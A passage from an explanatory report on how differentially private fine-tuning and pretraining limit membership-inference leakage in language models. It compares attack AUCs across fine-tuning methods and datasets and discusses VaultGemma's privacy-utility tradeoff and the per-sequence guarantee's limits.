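Under the same guarantee, the AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.98, and both extremes came from training only the last layer. That method was the most exposed of the four on chat dialogues and the least exposed on emails. A weaker attack, which used the original Pythia-1B as its reference, had an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.66 under that guarantee. An auditor who ran only the weaker attack could have concluded that all four methods were fairly safe.

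Some of the measured leakage may not be real. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the stronger attack reached an AUC of 0.80 on GitHub code, far above the privacy guarantee's limit of 0.525. If the guarantee was correct, something other than the leakage it covers must have raised the score. One possibility is that the reference model had trained on some of the texts used as non-members, so the attack partly detected the reference model's own training data. The same error could have inflated the scores at $\varepsilon = 8$.

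Marek and colleagues conclude that models leak more when the fine-tuning data resembles the pretraining data. The evidence for this is mixed at $\varepsilon = 8$. The average AUC was 0.78 on chat dialogues, which were not in the pretraining data, and between 0.76 and 0.81 on datasets drawn from the same sources as the pretraining data. Only German Wikipedia was clearly lower, at 0.67.

When two fine-tuning methods reached the same prediction quality on GitHub code (a perplexity of 4.8), the attack's AUC was 0.60 for a LoRA adapter and 0.83 for training all the weights.

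Google also applied differential privacy to pretraining. It trained the 1-billion-parameter VaultGemma on the Gemma 2 data with $\varepsilon \le 2$. According to the figures in *VaultGemma*, training processed each sequence about four times on average, yet a test on roughly a million samples detected no exact or approximate memorization. Google's ordinary Gemma models all had detectable memorization. The protection made the model less capable. It answered 11% of questions correctly on a trivia test, while the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size answered 40%, and its overall performance was similar to that of GPT-2 models from about five years earlier.

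The guarantee covers one 1,024-token sequence at a time, and repeated copies count as separate sequences. The training data could include the same document up to seven times. For seven copies of a sequence together, the guarantee weakens from $\varepsilon = 2$ to $\varepsilon = 14$, and the permitted change in probability grows from a factor of about 7 to more than a million. To extend the formal protection to repeated personal details, a developer would therefore have to remove the copies first or define the guarantee for each person instead of each sequence.
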